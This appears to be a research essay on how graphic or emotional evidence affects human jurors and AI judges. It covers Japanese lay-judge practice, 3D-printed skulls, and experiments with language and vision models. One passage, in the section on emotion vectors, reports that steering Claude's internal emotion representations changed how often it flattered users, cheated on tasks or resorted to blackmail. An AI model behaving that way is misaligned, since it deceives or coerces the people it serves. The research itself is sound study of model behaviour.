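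Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, concluded from the wider research that limiting instructions work better when the judge gives a reason for them, when they come at the end of the trial, and when jurors deliberate. His conclusion about timing contradicts Cush and Goodman-Delahunty's result, but both could be right because he was writing about limiting instructions in general. An early warning may help jurors brace themselves for an upsetting picture, while an instruction about other kinds of evidence may work best when it is fresh in their minds. A judge who is unsure can give the instruction twice. If Sklansky is right about deliberation, experiments in which volunteers decide alone will underestimate how much instructions help.

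### Japan's lay judges

Courts in Japan have gone further than instructions and often alter the evidence itself, largely because of what it did to one woman.

Since 2009, randomly selected citizens have decided guilt and sentences alongside professional judges in Japan's most serious criminal trials. In March 2013, a woman in her sixties served as a lay judge at the trial of a man accused of stabbing a married couple to death in Fukushima Prefecture. The Japan Times reported that she saw a colour photograph of the scene, with a pool of blood, and heard a recording of the wife asking for an ambulance. She vomited at lunch that day, then had flashbacks almost every day and could not sleep. Later that month, a doctor diagnosed a stress disorder. The Supreme Court offered lay judges up to five free counselling sessions, but she could not afford to travel to Tokyo for them.

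She sued the government for ¥2 million. According to The Japan Times, the government argued that the system was reasonable because it let the public take part in justice, and that people could ask to be excused. In 2014 the Fukushima District Court accepted that her service had caused the disorder but dismissed her claim. It found the photographs and the recording relevant and necessary to prove the case. It also thought courts could greatly reduce the strain on lay judges by excusing people more flexibly and selecting evidence more carefully.

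In *裁判員裁判における刺激証拠の適切な採否のあり方*, an article on when Japanese courts should admit shocking evidence, Sodezaki (2025) traces the use of softened evidence to this judgment. Before a trial, the court now asks why the lay judges need to see an upsetting item and whether a doctor's explanation would be enough. If they need to see something, the court considers a substitute.

| Original | Usual substitute | What the substitute can lose |
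|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | Black-and-white print or drawing | Colour, depth and fine detail |
| Security camera video | Still images | Movement and timing |
| Sound recording | Transcript | Tone of voice |
| Bloodstained weapon | Photograph | Weight and feel |

In Japan, the legal test is whether examining the evidence is "necessary". Judges weigh how much the evidence would prove against the harm of using it. As under Rule 403, that harm includes the danger that strong feelings will distort the decision. But Japanese judges also count lay judges' distress as a harm in itself, which is not one of the six problems in Rule 403. They have a practical reason to do so, since nearly 70% of the candidates called in 2023 declined to serve, and about 40% of respondents to a Supreme Court survey that year were anxious about seeing photographs of bodies.

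Protecting people from graphic evidence can make their judgments less accurate. In 2016 a court in Tachikawa, in western Tokyo, tried a man for attempted murder during a taxi robbery. The dispute was over whether he had intended to kill. A dashboard camera had recorded the whole attack, which gave the court some of the best evidence on that question, and both the prosecution and the defence wanted the lay judges to watch the recording. The court agreed on conditions that included playing the sound and picture separately and showing the picture in black and white. On the day, it also demanded that the picture be as small as possible and the sound so quiet that it was hard to make out. Both sides objected that this hid the defendant's expression and muffled his strange cries, but the court overruled them.

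### What softening removes

Softening a photograph can destroy some of the evidence in it. In a neglect case that reached the Osaka High Court in 2021, a pathologist had concluded that the victim died of cold and malnutrition, but the defence suggested other causes. Photographs of the organs showed blood of different colours on the two sides of the heart and black spots on the stomach lining. Sodezaki cites a commentator who thought these features hard to reproduce in a drawing. A black-and-white print would have removed the difference in colour. The court upheld the decision to show the photographs, some of them partly masked, because no adequate substitute existed.

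The Tokyo High Court reached the opposite result in a 2018 case about whether a dead man's wounds came from a fall or a beating. The defence wanted the photographs admitted, calling them the best objective evidence of how the wounds arose. The court replied that people without medical training could not interpret them correctly. It said the question was which expert reasoned more soundly, and that drawings were enough to follow the experts' explanations. Sodezaki doubts that anyone can tell from testimony alone which expert to believe, since experts belong to rival camps. Relying on a drawing is also a problem in such a case because the illustrator has to decide whether the edge of a wound is ragged or smooth, which may be exactly what the experts disagree about.

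Some courts have refused to admit even drawings. In another case from 2018, the two sides disagreed about how an attack had happened, and the trial court refused to admit either photographs or drawings of the wounds. The Fukuoka High Court held that the trial court was wrong because at least a minimal drawing was necessary, and it admitted the evidence itself. Prosecutors have also complained that some courts make them recolour blood green or blue, or mask so much of a picture that nobody can tell what it shows.

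The Yokohama District Court's minutes, *裁判員経験者の意見交換会議事要録* (2019), record a meeting at which six former lay judges discussed with a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and two judges what it is like to decide a case from softened evidence. One man had served at a double murder trial in which the prosecution asked for a death sentence and the defence for an acquittal. The court showed him a sepia photograph of a body in a suitcase, blurred so heavily that he couldn't tell what it was without an explanation and an accompanying drawing. He thought it would have been better to show the original.

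A woman who had judged a stabbing case wanted to know how much blood a fruit knife would draw, but she could not tell from the pictures, whose colours had been altered. She wondered whether the change had some hidden purpose. Justice Souter warned of this kind of suspicion in *Old Chief*.

Others at the meeting explained what they had learned from originals. One man had held a metal pipe used in an attempted murder, and its weight convinced him that the attacker had strongly intended to kill. He doubted that he would have learned this from a photograph. Another had read a transcript of a fatal attack in a car while listening to the recording, and thought that hearing the voices helped him understand what had happened. The defence lawyer asked why the recording was necessary, since the defendant seemed to dispute only whether he had given certain orders. The man replied that it would be irresponsible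 to choose a prison sentence without knowing what the crime had been like.

The pipe is the stronger example because its weight was evidence of intent. The recording mainly helped the man feel entitled to pass sentence. That matters too, and Souter would probably have sympathised, but it doesn't show that the sentence was more accurate.

These six people probably tolerate gore better than most, because courts let anxious candidates ask to be excused and people traumatised by a trial may not want to come back and discuss it. The court summary *裁判員等経験者との意見交換会* (2024) records more varied reactions at another meeting. One former lay judge was relieved not to have seen any photographs of the body. Another had seen a drawing instead, found it less realistic than a photograph, and took care not to guess at what it left out. That is a good way to treat a drawing, but it requires noticing that something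 is missing. An AI judge that reads a short description faces the same difficulty, and may assume that whatever the description omits is ordinary.

### How much detail a drawing needs

A 2019 experiment in Japan examined how detailed a drawing for a trial should be. Illustrators drew the injuries from three real deaths in styles ranging from bare diagrams to realistic pictures that included the surroundings. Thirty-seven health-science students chose the most and least suitable style for each case, and 26 completed the questionnaire properly.

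The students tended to prefer a middle level of detail, which exaggerated some features and simplified others. It was the most popular choice in two cases and tied with a realistic drawing in the third. Most students rejected the barest diagram as the least suitable in two cases, and the realistic drawing with its surroundings in the other. Students who rejected a realistic drawing reported much stronger negative emotions than those who rejected the barest diagram. Seventeen forensic doctors also mostly favoured the middle level, except for a neck wound that the illustrators had drawn in black and white, where slightly more doctors chose a realistic drawing with shading. Several of them explained that colour helps to show how deep a wound is.

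These results prove very little about trials. The sample was only 26 students, and the researchers chose them partly because they expected health-science students to cope well with drawings of dead bodies. The students rated their emotions only for the drawings they had picked as most or least suitable, so the differences may partly reflect who picked which drawing. More importantly, the researchers neither tested whether the students understood the wounds better nor compared the drawings with photographs, so the experiment can't show that a drawing is less distressing than a photograph or leads to fairer verdicts. The mock-jury results on black-and-white photographs conflict, but those studies did measure verdicts.

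### Skulls on screens and in the hand

Forensic scientists can now scan a victim's bones and show jurors a three-dimensional image or a printed model, without blood or soft tissue. *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence* (Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2019) compared these with photographs. In the study, 91 mock jurors listened to a recorded trial about a man with a fractured skull and had to decide whether he had fallen or the defendant had pushed him. While the expert testified, they saw photographs of a skull, a 3D image of it on a screen, or a 3D print they could pass around.

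| Format | Said they understood the technical language | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 19 of 24 (79%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| 3D image on a screen | 30 of 34 (88%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
| 3D print | 31 of 33 (94%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |

According to the abstract, 3D imaging improves jurors' understanding, but chance could easily explain the differences in the middle column (p = .243). The jurors also only reported whether they had understood, and people can be wrong about that. The difference in guilty votes is not significant either (p = .113), but it is large enough to be worrying if real. About 62% of the jurors who convicted gave the force needed to break the skull as their reason, although nobody in the trial had mentioned force. The researchers suggest caution about printed models until there is more research.

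A 3D-printed skull is a poor guide to the force behind an injury. Henningsen, Thorlacius-Ussing and colleagues (2023), in *3D printed skulls in court*, interviewed 29 Danish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and forensic pathologists, who read an autopsy report and then examined a print of the fractured skull. One defence lawyer pointed out that jurors can learn something by lifting a heavy bat, but not by handling a plastic skull that lacks the weight and strength of bone.

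Most of the Danish participants thought the fractures were more severe after they had seen the print. They didn't regard this as a problem, because few of them had been able to picture the injury from the report. But the people who made the print had "enhanced" the fracture lines to fit the case story better and added rods to hold loose pieces in place. This editing may have made the fractures seem more severe, and the interviews can't show by how much. An accurate model could also make an injury seem less serious. Several defence lawyers noted that people who hear the word "fracture" tend to imagine a complete break, so a print of a hairline crack could help the defendant.

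Evidence can still be distressing when it shows no blood. Fawcett, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, gave four small groups of mock jurors, 13 students in all, a 3D print of a real murder victim's skull with bullet wounds. Some were nervous about picking it up. One said it was creepy only because she knew it was a copy of somebody's actual head. If people are upset by knowing that the victim was real, a cleaner picture will not help much, and neither will a written description that makes this clear.

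The same experiment shows how a substitute can weaken good evidence. The print came from a medical scan of the victim, but two students in one group thought someone had made it from photographs. One of them gave this as a reason for the group's not-guilty verdict, even though all three members believed the defendant had done it.

### The author of a substitute

Whoever makes a substitute for a photograph chooses what to leave out. Photographers make choices too, such as the angle and the lighting, but a camera also records details they never thought about, while a drawing includes only what the illustrator decided to draw. In the Japanese experiment, somebody had to decide which features of a wound to exaggerate, and in the Danish one, somebody decided that the fracture lines needed to stand out more. Neither choice was dishonest, but both depended on an opinion about what mattered in the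 case, and the fact-finder is supposed to form that opinion.

Courts have some protection against this because lawyers on both sides can compare a drawing with the photograph, object to it, and question the expert who uses it. Sodezaki adds a sensible rule that the side offering the evidence should state what it is meant to prove, and that any alteration should preserve whatever proves it. Turning a photograph black and white would be fine if the question were where the blood landed, but not if it were how the blood had changed colour over time. The rule is harder to apply to filtered descriptions for an AI judge, because a describer may write its account before anyone knows which detail a decision will depend on.

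Sodezaki also wants Japan to replace the "necessity" test with an explicit balancing test based on Rule 403. Judges now often reject shocking evidence as unnecessary without further explanation, and different courts treat similar pictures differently. Under the proposed test, judges would weigh a picture's value against listed dangers and ask whether admitting or excluding it would unfairly disadvantage one side, especially the accused. Sodezaki acknowledges that balancing also leaves judges plenty of discretion, but expects that a list of reasons would make their decisions easier to check. The American cases only partly support this expectation, since judges who apply the same list still disagree about gore. The proposal would most clearly help in cases like the one about the fall or the beating, where the defence wants the photographs and the accused suffers if the court refuses to admit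 them.

### Whether trained people need the same protection

Before 2009, Japan's professional judges examined the kind of evidence that courts now soften, and some former lay judges have asked why lay judges can't see it too. One possible answer is that training and experience protect professionals from being swayed.

Phalen (2018), in *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Forensic Judgments*, tested this with forensic psychologists, who advise courts on whether a defendant is mentally fit to stand trial and was legally sane at the time of the crime. Each read about a man accused of killing a woman with a knife, a description of her injuries and a report on his mental health. Some also received an envelope with two photographs of her throat wounds, either in colour or in black and white. Phalen had suspected that colour photographs might push the psychologists towards finding the man fit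 and sane, so that a court could try and punish him.

The photographs made no significant difference to the psychologists' judgments. But Phalen had posted the materials to 996 psychologists and could use only 42 replies, so the experiment had just a 39% chance of detecting an effect of the size she considered. She then gave the same task to 275 laypeople, and the photographs made no significant difference to their judgments either. The experiments therefore can't show that training protects people from the photographs' influence. Gruesome photographs may matter less when people are judging a defendant's state of mind than when they are deciding whether he committed the crime.

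The psychologists did differ from the laypeople in how they used the rest of the evidence. Their opinions on fitness for trial and on sanity each followed their reading of the evidence about that question, while laypeople drew on a mixture of evidence for both. This skill could protect a fact-finder from an irrelevant photograph, although Phalen found the pattern in an exploratory analysis and had not predicted it.

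Professionals still react to gruesome pictures. Of the 30 psychologists who received an envelope of photographs and returned the questionnaire, six reported that they had not looked at the photographs. A Danish prosecutor told Henningsen and colleagues that they had no trouble looking at the printed skull but would have closed a folder of autopsy photographs. Another prosecutor described a colleague who refused to show a photograph because it was too gruesome, even though it was the main evidence of a wound's depth and therefore of the intent to kill. A better test of the effect of training would ask experienced judges to decide a case using photographs known to change laypeople's verdicts in that case.

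## Experiments on AI judges that read emotional text

Even when an AI judge reads a filtered description instead of seeing the photograph, the description can be vivid. "A man with a head wound" and "a father begging for help as blood runs into his eyes" might describe the same picture. In the mock-jury experiments that kept the crime the same, graphic wording made little difference to verdicts. Language models might react more strongly because they learn from human writing, where harrowing descriptions often come with condemnation.

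### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave language models an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and to a group of law students. In the case, an international tribunal had convicted a military chief of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

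Some participants received an earlier decision that pointed towards upholding the conviction, and others received one that pointed towards overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's attitude after the war should affect the legal question.

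OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The published differences between the groups fit these figures for convictions upheld:

| Defendant | Earlier decision favours | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 4 of 10 | 91% | 25 of 25 |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 7 of 7 | 92% | 24 of 25 |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 5 of 6 | 60% | 20 of 25 |
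| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 7 of 8 | 61% | 18 of 25 |

The judges upheld 14 of 15 convictions of the unsympathetic man but only 9 of 16 convictions of the sympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld 42 of 50 convictions of the unsympathetic man and 45 of 50 of the sympathetic one, a small difference in the opposite direction that chance could explain. It did respond to the law, upholding 49 of 50 convictions when the earlier decision favoured upholding them and 38 of 50 when it did not.

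Almost all of the sympathy effect among judges comes from the top row, where six of them overturned the conviction. Six decisions are weak evidence about judges in general, and the defendants differed in nationality as well as in how sympathetic they were. Posner and Saran mention a second experiment, about a car accident, in which neither the law nor sympathy influenced 61 human judges. Language models given that case mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy. The evidence that models ignore sympathy is therefore more consistent across the two cases than the evidence that judges are influenced by it.

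None of the judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. An AI judge's explanations are likewise a poor way to find out whether emotional wording affected it. The reliable method is to change the wording and see whether the decision changes.

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, partly because it decided like a student, and experienced judges sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule. This is a fair worry about courts, but it matters less for a platform that wants to apply one written policy to millions of posts, because its judge should ignore how likeable the poster seems.

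### Newer models and full documents

The GPT-4o result is now dated, and Posner and Saran's results for newer models are less clear-cut. GPT-4o could not take in all the documents at once, so they gave it summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier decision. Four of the newer models could read everything. They ran each model at two or more settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

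| Model | Trial judgment and earlier decision | Sympathy effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summaries | None in seven runs |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Full text | None in two runs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full text | One of two runs, reversed |
| GPT-4.1 | Full text | One of two runs |
| Llama 4 Scout | Full text | Both runs |

Four of the eight runs with full documents showed a sympathy effect, and in three of those the effect went in the same direction as the judges'. Language models therefore do not always ignore sympathy, though in most of these runs the earlier decision still mattered much more.

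Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle details that made the defendant sympathetic. If so, a platform could protect an AI judge from emotional material by summarising it. But the summaries can't have removed those details, because by Posner and Saran's own account they appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

The models that read the full text may simply differ from those that read summaries. Or an earlier decision may seem less clear-cut in full than in summary, which leaves more room for sympathy. The sympathy effects came largely from cases where the earlier decision favoured overturning the conviction, so the law conflicted with the models' general tendency to uphold. Testing the same model on both the summaries and the full text would help separate these explanations.

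Instructions about sympathy did not work as intended on GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them, and the earlier decision no longer had a significant effect on its rulings. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, a sympathy effect appeared. They present this as making the model more like a human judge, but the effect they report is in the opposite direction, with the model agreeing more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction. An engineer who tells an AI judge to ignore emotional language should check what else the instruction changes.

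### Simulated jurors and a defendant's speech

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, asked 20 models to play jurors instead of judges. GPT-5.4 created 500 deliberately controversial criminal cases, two possible defendants for each case, and 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics. A practising lawyer checked the cases. The models decided each case with and without a speech of about 15 sentences in which the defendant might plead self-defence, express remorse or appeal for sympathy.

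The models chose "not guilty" or a specific crime, and Wu converted each verdict to a severity score from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the gravest crime. The speech made five of the models more lenient on average and the other fifteen harsher. These six show the range:

| Model | Average change in severity | Verdicts more lenient | Verdicts harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.55 | 15% | 5% |
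| GPT-5 Mini | −0.33 | 14% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.05 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.11 | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3 | +0.59 | 11% | 19% |

Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. Wu compares this with research suggesting that jurors make up their minds early and rarely change them. The comparison is doubtful because a model that decides a case from scratch with the speech included has no first impression to preserve.

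Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o decisions with the same settings, 24 changed. Wu used a lower temperature, which should make such changes less common, but only a second run without the speech would show how many verdicts change by chance. The average changes are more reliable because each is calculated from roughly 10,000 pairs of verdicts.

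It is harder to tell how much of the change came from emotion, because a speech also contains claims about what happened. In one case, a Gemini 3 Flash juror convicted the defendant without her speech but acquitted her with it. In the speech, she explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation, so the acquittal may have been a response to a legal excuse. Isolating the effect of emotion would require a third version of each case, with the same claims in flat language, much as the mock-jury experiments needed neutral photographs.

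Wu instead had the lawyer rate the emotional force and remorse of each speech, and tested whether the ratings predicted the changes. More emotional speeches went with more lenient verdicts in a modest majority of models, but with harsher ones in some, including Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek's models tended to be more lenient when a speech showed more remorse, while jurors played by Grok and a few GPT models often treated remorse as an admission. The most consistent influence was a match between the juror's politics and the defendant's background, which made the speech more effective in most models.

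Wu also gave 25 of the cases to 12 people without legal training. The speech made 13% of their verdicts more lenient and 17% harsher, and it raised average severity by 0.29. On the same cases, the change in the models' average severity ranged from -0.50 for Gemini 3 Flash to +0.92 for Qwen3. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, and an engineer can't assume that a moving plea will help the person who makes it.

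### Why both studies can be right

Posner and Saran told their models to act as appeal judges, who are supposed to disregard sympathy. Wu told the jurors that their own background might affect the decision and instructed them to "especially consider the speech from the defendant", so a model that ignored the speech would not have been following the prompt.

The emotional appeals were also very different. In the war crimes case, the sympathetic details were a small part of a legal record whose trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words, whereas Wu's defendants spoke directly to the jury and often offered a reason to acquit. The appeal judges had only two options on a point of law, while the jurors chose from a list of crimes in cases Wu had designed to be arguable. A slight shift toward leniency could lead a model to choose manslaughter over murder in Wu's experiment, but it might not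 change a decision to uphold a conviction.

Content review can resemble either experiment, depending on the rule. Sympathy can have little effect on the decision if the rule bans any image of an exposed wound. But if it bans violent pictures posted to shock, the reviewer has to judge the poster's motive, and the caption may be as emotional as a defendant's speech.

Other experiments have found larger effects by adding emotion to moral questions. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models. Positive emotional context raised their ratings of an action's acceptability by up to 1.21 points, and negative context lowered them by up to 1.15. There were exceptions, such as remorse, which raised the ratings. Larger models were less susceptible than smaller ones, and people did not show the same systematic shifts.

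The emotional context reversed the models' ranking of a reasonable claim and an unreasonable one in up to 20% of cases in one dataset. Such reversals show how a push towards condemnation can make a judge worse at telling harmful content from harmless content. Suppose vivid wording adds 10 points to an AI judge's violation score. If every description is equally vivid, an engineer can correct for this by raising the cut-off by 10 points. But if some descriptions are vivid and others flat, a harmless post described vividly can score higher than a harmful one described flatly, and no single cut-off will separate them correctly.

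Emotion from the person asking is a separate problem. In *Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026), models supported hasty decisions an average of 12.9 points more when users expressed emotion. The effect was significant in five of six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, but not in Claude Opus. An appeal from an upset poster may sway an AI judge in the same way. A third-person description of a picture probably has less of this effect, since nobody in the description is asking for the judge's approval.

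### One named victim or millions

Giving the victim a name and a story can also make an account more moving. Psychologists have long claimed that people give more to one identified victim than to a large group described with statistics, although a recent large replication found no such effect. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) asked 16 language models how much of a $5 budget to donate.

The models gave an average of $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones. Raiyan reports that this effect, 0.22 standard deviations, is about twice the human average. That comparison is shaky, because the spread of answers among 16 models has little to do with the spread among people. The 27-cent difference is also small, and the models differed widely. Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to identified victims and $3.18 to statistical ones, while GPT-5.2 gave less to identified victims ($3.27) than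 to statistical ones ($3.95). Gemini 2.5 Flash gave everyone the full $5, so the test could not show whether it would favor either group.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the effect from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. Only instructions to reason about lives saved per dollar reliably removed it. Engineers who hope reasoning will keep a touching story from swaying an AI judge should therefore specify what the judge should reason about.

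In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated a person's moral character higher when that person was a victim. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, about the same as in people's ratings, to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dawtry and colleagues studied the opposite effect, victim derogation. Rating victims higher could still lead to mistakes if an AI judge has to decide which of two injured people started a fight and the description presents only one of them as a victim.

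### Whether distressing text affects the next case

A human reviewer who has just read about a massacre may judge the next post differently. The idea that language models are similarly affected goes back at least to *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), which tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a psychiatric questionnaire and a test of social bias.

In another experiment, described in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues put traumatic stories before the items of an anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4's average score rose from 30.8 to 67.8, on a scale from 20 to 80, and fell to 44.4 when they added a relaxation exercise. The researchers use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these answers. The stories were in the first person, so the model may have been answering as the narrator would. The experiment did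 not test whether any later decision changed.

*Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* tested the effect on later decisions by having ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shop for groceries on a fixed budget before and after reading traumatic stories. The stories had nothing to do with the task, but over 2,250 runs they consistently made the baskets less healthy, by at least one standard deviation. The models may have inferred that a distressed shopper would want comfort food, which would be a reasonable guess about the user rather than a lapse in judgment.

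The simplest precaution with an AI judge is to start a new conversation for each post. Judging posts in batches is cheaper, but it lets one post influence the next. Wu's prompt listed several cases to judge, so a speech in one case could in principle have affected the verdicts on others. A new conversation doesn't help when the distressing passage and the relevant facts are in the same description.

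### Representations of emotion inside a model

Researchers can also look for emotion in a model's internal activity. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found that language models represent emotions in a consistent structure that carries over to text in five languages. The researchers could alter how a model perceived the emotion in a text without changing the text's meaning.

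*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity while it processed the stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

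These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed the vectors' activity.

The researchers then added vectors to the model's activity, a technique called steering, while it chose between pairs of activities. They scored its preferences with Elo ratings, as used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Other experiments changed how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail. The representations therefore affect what the model does, as well as helping it describe other people's feelings.

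Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that Claude feels anything. A model needs some representation of fear, whether or not it feels any, to predict what a frightened character will do next. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The researchers also found no emotional state that persists in the model's activity, although the model can draw on the emotion in earlier parts of a conversation. Distressing text could therefore affect later answers without creating a lasting mood.

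Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argues that Claude's emotion vectors only partly resemble human emotions. Human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, whereas Claude's patterns are uniform. Human emotions also reorganise people's attention, motivation and how quickly they decide, and the experiments on Claude did not show anything comparable. These differences are a good reason not to call the vectors emotions in the human sense.

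A model's own account of its emotions is weaker evidence than its internal activity. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled while playing different characters and labelled its emotion and strategy as it went. In one condition, it described itself 302 times as cautious and risk-seeking at once. The paper explains this as the model choosing its bet first and then adding an emotion that suited the story. An AI judge that writes "this disturbing image clearly violates the policy" may also have chosen its verdict first and added the emotion afterwards.

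Steering could provide a better test. Psychologists struggle to change a juror's disgust without also changing the evidence, but a researcher with access to a model's internal activity can suppress the disgust vector while leaving a graphic description unchanged. If the AI judge then flagged fewer permitted posts and just as many harmful ones, disgust would have been making it less accurate. If it flagged fewer of both, the vector might only have been lowering its threshold for flagging posts, or it might have been helping it recognise harm. The researcher would have to keep the vector's activity within the range that real descriptions produce, because strong enough steering can change a model's answers even if the vector normally has little influence on them.

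## Experiments on AI judges that see images

An AI judge shown a photograph instead of a written description has to work out the facts from the image, so it may reach a different verdict simply because it misread the picture. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of seeing by giving models the same moral dilemmas in three formats.

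### One dilemma in three formats

A program generated dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway tram would kill some people and save others. It drew each one as a scene from a simple video game, with the text of the dilemma inside the picture. The model had to answer yes or no to a proposed action.

In text mode, the model read a short, structured description. In caption mode, it first described the picture and transcribed its text, then decided from only the description and transcript. In image mode, it decided from the picture itself.

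Captions contain more detail than the structured text, so Yang and colleagues attribute any difference between text mode and caption mode to the added context. They attribute any further difference in image mode to seeing the picture, since the captions draw on the same one. For example, they measured how much more or less likely LLaMA-3.2-90B was to act when the action used harm to one person as a means of saving others. On a log-odds scale where negative numbers mean less likely to act, the effect was −0.42 in text mode, −0.24 in caption mode and +0.06 in image mode. By this reasoning, context raised the figure by 0.18 and seeing the picture raised it by another 0.30.

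The dataset has 84,240 samples. In 2,105 of them, only the number of lives at stake varied, from one life saved for every ten sacrificed to ten saved for every one. Another 71,895 changed one characteristic at a time, such as a person's age or profession, and 10,240 versions of the trolley problem changed several at once. The table shows how the probability of acting responded to the number of lives:

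| Model | Text mode | Image mode |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | Rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 as more lives were saved | Between 0.30 and 0.35 throughout |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | About 0.1 | Near 1.0 throughout |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rose | Much flatter |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Rose | Closer to text mode than the smaller Qwen model |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose | Much flatter |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Rose | Still rose |

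Caption mode mostly gave the same results as text mode, so the extra detail was not what flattened the choices.

LLaMA and LLaVA failed in different ways. LLaMA stopped distinguishing good trades from terrible ones, which resembles a loss of discriminability. LLaVA barely responded to the numbers in any mode, so the picture only changed its usual answer from no to yes, which is closer to a criterion shift. Yang and colleagues say the picture bypassed LLaVA's safety training, but they had chosen LLaVA as a model with very little safety training.

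Pictures also weakened the models' preferences about whom to save. In text mode, models strongly favoured humans over animals. They also favoured the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men and the poor over the rich. In image mode, nearly all these preferences shrank towards zero. Losing the preference for humans over animals looks like a failure, but it is less obvious that a judge gets worse by no longer favouring women or the poor.

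### Distraction or poor reading

The word "distraction" in the title implies that the picture disrupts reasoning the model could otherwise do. Alternatively, models may make less use of words drawn in a picture than of typed words.

Yang and colleagues checked that the models could copy the text in the images. In the samples that varied the number of lives, every model's copies matched the original by at least 95%, so LLaMA's flat choices were not due to illegible text. (The match was only 67% for GPT-4o-mini in the samples that changed several characteristics, partly because refusals counted as failures.) But copying a dilemma is easier than acting on it, and in image mode the model had to read the dilemma, choose and answer in a single word, whereas in caption mode it had already written the dilemma out before it decided.

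The results for wealth and education also suggest that the models read poorly. The pictures showed a character's species and profession, but the models learned about wealth and education mainly from the writing. If preferences about wealth and education weakened too, the characters' appearance can't fully explain the change.

A fourth mode, with both the picture and the typed dilemma, would have helped to settle this. If the choices stayed flat even with the text, the picture would be distracting the models, whereas if they recovered, the models had been failing to get the facts from the picture. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) tested a similar condition in a different task, about misreporting under an incentive. The behaviour of small vision-language models differed by an average of 14 percentage points depending on whether they received a scene as an image or as text. Adding one sentence that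 stated the facts alongside the image removed this gap. This suggests that the problem was poor reading of the image rather than distraction, at least for small models and simple scenes. If the same is true of moral dilemmas, an engineer could fix the problem by adding a description, without removing the image.

Yang and colleagues offer a more psychological explanation, that pictures trigger something in the models like people's fast, intuitive thinking. Their results don't fit this well, because in the theory they cite, fast emotional reactions make people refuse to harm one person to save others, whereas the pictures made several models more willing to do so. They also report that Gemini refused less often in image mode, but it had refused only about 1% of the time in text mode, after they had set its adjustable safety filters to block nothing.

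The pictures were blocky game scenes without realistic injuries and had little emotional force, so the experiment provides evidence about image input but almost no evidence about gore.

The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on newer ones. Newer models might do better, since Gemini was steady and the larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one. But size alone is not enough, because LLaMA was the largest of the open models and its choices flattened almost completely.

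*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial parallel. It compared models' choices in a text-only dilemma with their choices in a matching scene from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which androids come into conflict with people. Nine of the 12 models changed their choices significantly. But the game scene also included dialogue and a running memory of the story, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the pictures. The models, which included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

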